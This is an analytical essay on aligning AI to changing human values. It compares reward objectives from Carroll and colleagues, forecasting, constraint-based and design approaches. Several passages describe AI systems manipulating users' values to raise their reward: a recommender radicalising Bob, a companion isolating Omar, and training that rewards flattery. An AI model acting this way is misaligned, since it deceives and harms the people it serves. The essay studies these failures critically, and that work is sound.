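AI companions are designed to create attachments. If 90% of users say after six months that they are glad they started, the companion may have improved their lives, or they may only have grown fond of it. A developer could learn more by also asking people in the trial's no-AI group whether they are glad they went without. If 90% of them say yes too, their answers don't show which choice was better. It would be more informative if only one group had regrets, although Harman doubts that even this would always show which choice was right.

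## What should an AI be aligned to if human values will move?

Even if we can tell fair changes in values from unfair ones, we still have to decide which values an AI should follow while they are changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier request or her present one. It may also have helped change her values, if it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health left her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well.

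### When the AI can change the score

An AI usually learns to maximise a fixed measure of what a person wants, called a reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can then change θ as well as the state of the world, *s*, with probability

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

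When a person's θ changes, they may score the same action differently than before, so the AI needs a rule for which scores count. Treating θ as just another fact about the world doesn't supply this rule, because the AI would still need to know which θ to use to score each action.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, which they call objectives. They found that each either tends to permit influence people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

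A small invented example shows how the objectives differ. An AI can influence a person or leave them alone, and the results last three months. Leaving them alone scores 6 a month by both their present values and the new values they might come to hold. Influencing them scores 2 a month by their present values and 9 by the new ones, which they would then hold from the second month on.

| Objective | Whose values score each month | Influence | Leave alone | Choice |
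|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The values the person holds that month | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | 18 | Influence |
| Final reward | The values they hold at the end | 27 | 18 | Influence |
| Initial reward | The values they held at the start | 6 | 18 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The values they would have held without the AI | 6 | 18 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI must not alter how values develop | Forbidden | 18 | Leave alone |
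| Myopic reward | Present values, looking one month ahead | 2 | 6 | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever values the designer considers correct | 6 or 27 | 18 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Both sets, and the AI must do at least as well as inaction by each | 6 and 27 | 18 and 18 | Leave alone |

Real-time reward can favor influencing people's values, though it sounds fair because it lets people judge each moment by the values they have at the time. Influence lowers the score by 4 points in the first month and raises it by 3 in every later one, so the total is higher with influence from the third month on. Even if the first month with influence scored −100 instead of 2, the total would be higher after 37 months. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly weak conditions, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have a reason to bring about new values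 if they would give higher scores on average.

Having a recommender plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait scores well immediately but reduces users' trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the short term keeps serving it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

These objectives resemble methods that developers already use. Recommenders that maximise engagement over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward because the raters judge after reading. This training rewards anything that wins the rater over, including flattery.

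### One set of numbers, two stories

Caution is less attractive than the table suggests, because the same numbers can describe harmful or beneficial influence. Suppose an AI companion persuades Omar that his friends aren't worth the trouble. He would score the life ahead of him at 2 today, but at 9 once persuaded. Now suppose an AI tutor coaxes a boy who finds the cello tedious into practising until he loves it. He would also score the coming months at 2 today and 9 later. Five of the eight objectives rule out both the manipulation and the music lessons, and two allow both. Under the eighth, privileged reward, the answer depends on what the designer chose to privilege.

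Carroll and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a recommender turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. The actions, scores and probabilities are identical in both cases, so no general formula that uses only these can classify one as wrong and the other as acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the numbers are incomplete because they leave out *how* the AI changed each person, which criteria of legitimacy examine. But they doubt that anyone could get everything morally relevant into a reward function. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each of the eight objectives fails in some case, but don't show how often it would fail in practice, and other objectives are possible. Carroll and colleagues also note that people generally manage to help friends whose wishes change, even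 without a theory of how to do it.

### Present values and informed preferences

The simplest target is what people value now, which corresponds to initial reward. Its main fault is that it can prevent their values from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who currently endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging this thinking, even if the user would otherwise have come to question it.

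Aligning an AI to a person's present values does not reliably prevent influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his present ambition would urge him to become a poet and to remain one even after he no longer wanted to.

To align an AI to people's present values, a developer has to measure those values well but doesn't have to forecast them. A rough idea of how fast values are moving would still help the developer judge how soon the measurement will be out of date.

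Perhaps the AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this alignment with informed preferences and consider it a partial solution. It works well if Alice orders fast food because she misread a blood test. But she might have all the facts and have come to care more about enjoying her meals than about living to ninety. Her old and new preferences are then equally informed, so this target doesn't determine which ones the AI should follow.

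A developer who aligns an AI to people's informed preferences has to predict how they would respond to information or reflection they haven't had. When a preference rests on a factual mistake, it is often enough to predict which way the preference would change, and the developer can check by giving some people the facts. But nobody can observe what a person would want after years of ideal reflection, so a forecast of it could be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

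### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew proposes combining the values of past, present and future selves, which at least takes into account that Alice has more than one point of view. In the three-month example, if the present self has weight *w*, influencing the person scores 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w a month, and leaving them alone scores 6. The AI should therefore influence them if *w* is below about 0.43.

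As in Ana's case, a product could win by changing the person more thoroughly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the weights are hard to choose. They also object that the approach overlooks what makes someone a single person. It treats Alice's earlier request as the opinion of a separate Alice who disagrees with the present one, when the request was an attempt to bind herself.

This target requires forecasting the *size* of a change, sometimes very accurately. With *w* at 0.45, influence scores 5.85, so the AI leaves the person alone. But if the forecast rating of 9 is wrong and their later self would rate the new life at 9.5, the total is about 6.1 and the decision flips. Half a point on a ten-point scale is a small error when predicting the ratings of a mind that doesn't exist yet.

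### Forecast values

Ghenis proposes predicting what people would value if they had material abundance, good information and time to deliberate, and using that prediction to inform what AI systems follow. As a clue to the effect of abundance, Ghenis points out that 67% of the highest-earning quarter of Americans accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the lowest-earning quarter. Ghenis concedes that this doesn't show that money changes values, since education or city life might explain the gap.

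A forecast of values for a rich society that deliberates well will differ from one for an unequal society with polarised media, so whoever chooses the conditions it assumes largely chooses the values. Ghenis would also align AI with the long rise in acceptance of same-sex relations and discount the fall since 2021, while accepting that nobody yet knows whether the fall will last. Many readers will share that preference, but it is partly a moral one that better forecasting can't replace.

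Even a perfect forecast would show only what people *will* value. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that by 2040 most people will see nothing wrong with employers reading their workers' private messages. That prediction gives an AI no reason to help employers do it now. It might give some reason if people were going to reach this view through honest argument, but then the justification would come from the quality of the argument. Ghenis agrees that predicting people's values doesn't establish what an AI should do, and would use forecasts to inform democratic debate but ban using them to override people's stated preferences unless voters have agreed to it.

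Another problem is that acting on a forecast may help make it true. In the three-month example, the person will adopt the new values if the AI influences them and keep the old ones if it doesn't. Either choice would then match the values the AI had predicted.

The same can happen to a whole society. Let N be the share of people who would hold some view if no AI acted on a forecast, F the forecast, and k the strength with which AI systems that follow the forecast pull people towards it. The share who end up holding the view is

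Y = N + k(F − N)

and the forecaster's visible error is

F − Y = (1 − k)(F − N)

Suppose 40% of people would have thought slow replies rude in 2032 without AI influence, but the forecast was 60%. Assistants that follow the forecast begin to treat slow replies as rude and close half the gap, so k is 0.5. The share reaches 50%, and the forecast seems to have been wrong by 10 points when the real error was 20. If the next forecast extends this rise, the assistants will move opinion toward that one too. At k = 1, they close the whole gap and every forecast comes true. A good track record is normally the main reason to trust a forecaster, but the more influence AI has, the less that record shows about the forecaster's accuracy.

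When k is below 1, the only forecast that exactly matches its own outcome is F = N. A careful forecaster should therefore predict N, what would happen without the AI's pull. But estimating N requires separating AI's effect from everything else, which is attribution, the most demanding of the four levels of foresight.

Real norms may also be less orderly than the formula suggests. If people think slow replies are rude mainly because they expect others to think so, either a strict norm or a relaxed one could sustain itself. Widely used assistants could then bring about whichever norm the forecaster predicted.

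Aligning an AI to forecast values therefore requires more foresight than aligning it to any other target. It means predicting the size, date and cause of a shift, possibly decades ahead and under conditions that have never existed. Even three-year forecasts of American attitudes have typically missed by several points.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give up looking for the right snapshot of a person's values. They argue that AI systems inevitably help to form preferences, so developers should set limits on how they do it. The AI still tries to improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

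- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't set people's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person shouldn't look back at the end and wish things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** It may shift preferences only so far and so fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
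- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Together, these constraints distinguish Omar's case from the young cellist's better than the eight objectives do. If the companion convinces Omar by exaggerating how little his friends care about him, it violates epistemic integrity, whereas the tutor need not tell the boy anything false. Reflective endorsement wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since both Omar and the boy end up pleased. On its own, reflective endorsement would also make the contented slave's situation acceptable again, which is one reason to combine it with the other constraints.

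Bounded influence is the easiest to put into numbers. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between E[θ at time t, under π] and E[θ at time t, under π₀]

The gap at any one time must stay below a limit, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay below a second limit.

As written, this rule has two odd results. It adds up the gaps each month, so a small change that lasts can use more of the budget than a larger one that wears off. If the cello lessons shift the boy by 0.1 and the budget is 1.2, the budget is used up after a year, although he changed only once. A shift three times as large that wears off after three months would use only 0.9. The rule also compares expected preferences, so an AI equally likely to make someone stricter or more lenient could register as having no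 influence.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while in education a human tutor may be the better comparison. If a human teacher would also have led the boy to love the cello, the AI has hardly changed him relative to the baseline. That seems the right result, but it depends on the designer's view of what a good education does. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave open which baseline and limits to use and how to measure preferences, and describe these choices as partly moral.

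This target requires predicting how a particular system will change its users over weeks or months, and how they would have changed without it, with errors smaller than the permitted shift. It doesn't require predicting what society will value in 2040. Large enough trials could check the predictions for an average user, but not for a specific individual, because the same person can't be observed both with and without the system over the same period.

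### Design for value change

Some approaches assume that forecasts will be poor and try to make mistakes less harmful. Van de Poel proposed adaptability, flexibility and robustness as features that help a technology cope when values change after its release.

People can alter an adaptable product. In *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, a caregiver who no longer prizes efficiency turns off some of a device's automated functions. A flexible product can be used in a different way without being altered. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a granddaughter who feels uncomfortable monitoring her grandmother through a wearable device comes to value reassurance and connection more, and uses the device to check in often.

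Neither feature requires a developer to know which values will change, only that some might. But a flexible design accommodates the granddaughter's new values regardless of where they came from, which is a gap because the device itself may have helped to wear down her discomfort. Her grandmother's view of the monitoring may not have changed at all.

Robustness asks for a little more foresight. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend listing several sets of values that people might come to hold and choosing a design that remains "good enough" under all of them, even if it isn't the best for today. They suggest picking the design with the highest average score. Here are three invented designs for an AI companion:

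| Design | Today's values | If people come to expect instant replies | If people come to prize undivided human attention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to today | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Moderate | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Always available | 9 | 10 | 1 | 6.7 |

The always-available companion has the highest average score, although it would be a disaster in one of the three futures. If the aim is "good enough", it makes more sense to set a minimum score, such as 5, and compare only the designs that reach it in all three futures, which leaves only the moderate one.

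This is one of the better uses for techno-moral scenarios, because a developer needs to name the important possibilities but doesn't need their probabilities. A set of values that nobody thought of remains a risk. Lack of time is another obstacle. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel calls it worrying that competition leaves companies hardly any time to think about values in generative AI, let alone changing ones.

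### Revising the target on a schedule

A developer can also decide in advance when to reconsider the target. *Value Change Sensitive Design* argues for monitoring values from a technology's first design through its maintenance. For AI, reviews should happen on set dates rather than at each model release, since a company may replace its model several times a year while keeping the same principles behind it.

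To schedule reviews of an AI's alignment target, a developer only needs to forecast an upper limit on how fast values will change. If the developer can tolerate a target that is 5 points out of date, and values move by no more than 2 points a year, a review every two and a half years is enough. If values move by 5 points a year instead, the target will be 12.5 points out of date by the first review. An early survey would reveal the mistake, and the developer could bring the review forward.

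Reviews have a more serious weakness when the AI has already changed the people reviewers consult. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same each time the developer retrains the system on his preferences. Reviewers who rely on users' current approval will therefore tend to endorse whatever changes the AI has made in those users. They should also consult people who use the AI little or not at all.

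They could revise a set of standards instead of a list of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would respect a user's deeper values as well as their immediate requests. It would let those values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them, and it wouldn't pretend to know which of two options is better when they are hard to compare. With Alice, it might remind her what she asked for and why, ask whether something has changed, and then order the food if she still wants it. Doing this doesn't require predicting what Alice will value next year.

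The standards still depend on which ways of changing someone are acceptable. People disagree about that, and their views may shift, so this target needs scheduled reviews as much as the others do. But a request to respect someone's considered wishes can stay the same while the wishes change, so it should go out of date more slowly than a record of those wishes.

### Moral resilience

Swierstra puts more weight on society's ability to cope with moral change than on anyone's ability to foresee it. A morally resilient society is robust and flexible in how it treats its norms. It doesn't drop them whenever a new product makes them inconvenient, but it can revise them when they no longer work. Swierstra observes that promoters and critics of a technology both tend to treat today's morality as the fixed standard, with promoters promising that the technology will serve existing values and critics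 warning that it will damage them.

Swierstra's example is the Dutch shortage of donor organs. By 2013 people had proposed technical solutions, such as artificial organs, and moral ones, such as giving organs only to people willing to donate. Swierstra wrote that nobody could predict which would win, or needed to, as long as people expected such proposals and debated them openly. The Netherlands passed its donor law in 2018 without a forecast, although people there had been arguing about organ donation since the 1970s.

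Resilience requires the least foresight of these approaches. Swierstra recommends scenarios and vignettes as exercises for the moral imagination, which can be useful even if none of them comes true. But resilience depends on conditions that AI may weaken. People have to notice that a norm is under strain, disagree about it publicly, and have enough time to reach an answer. The Dutch kidney shortage was obvious because patients were on a waiting list. A slow change in what friends expect of each other has no such visible sign, and people may settle their doubts about it alone with a chatbot.

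Resilience is a quality of people and institutions, so a developer can't simply set it as an alignment target, but can avoid undermining it. For example, when someone asks whether a friend was wrong to take a day to reply, an assistant could explain why people disagree about this and suggest asking the friend.
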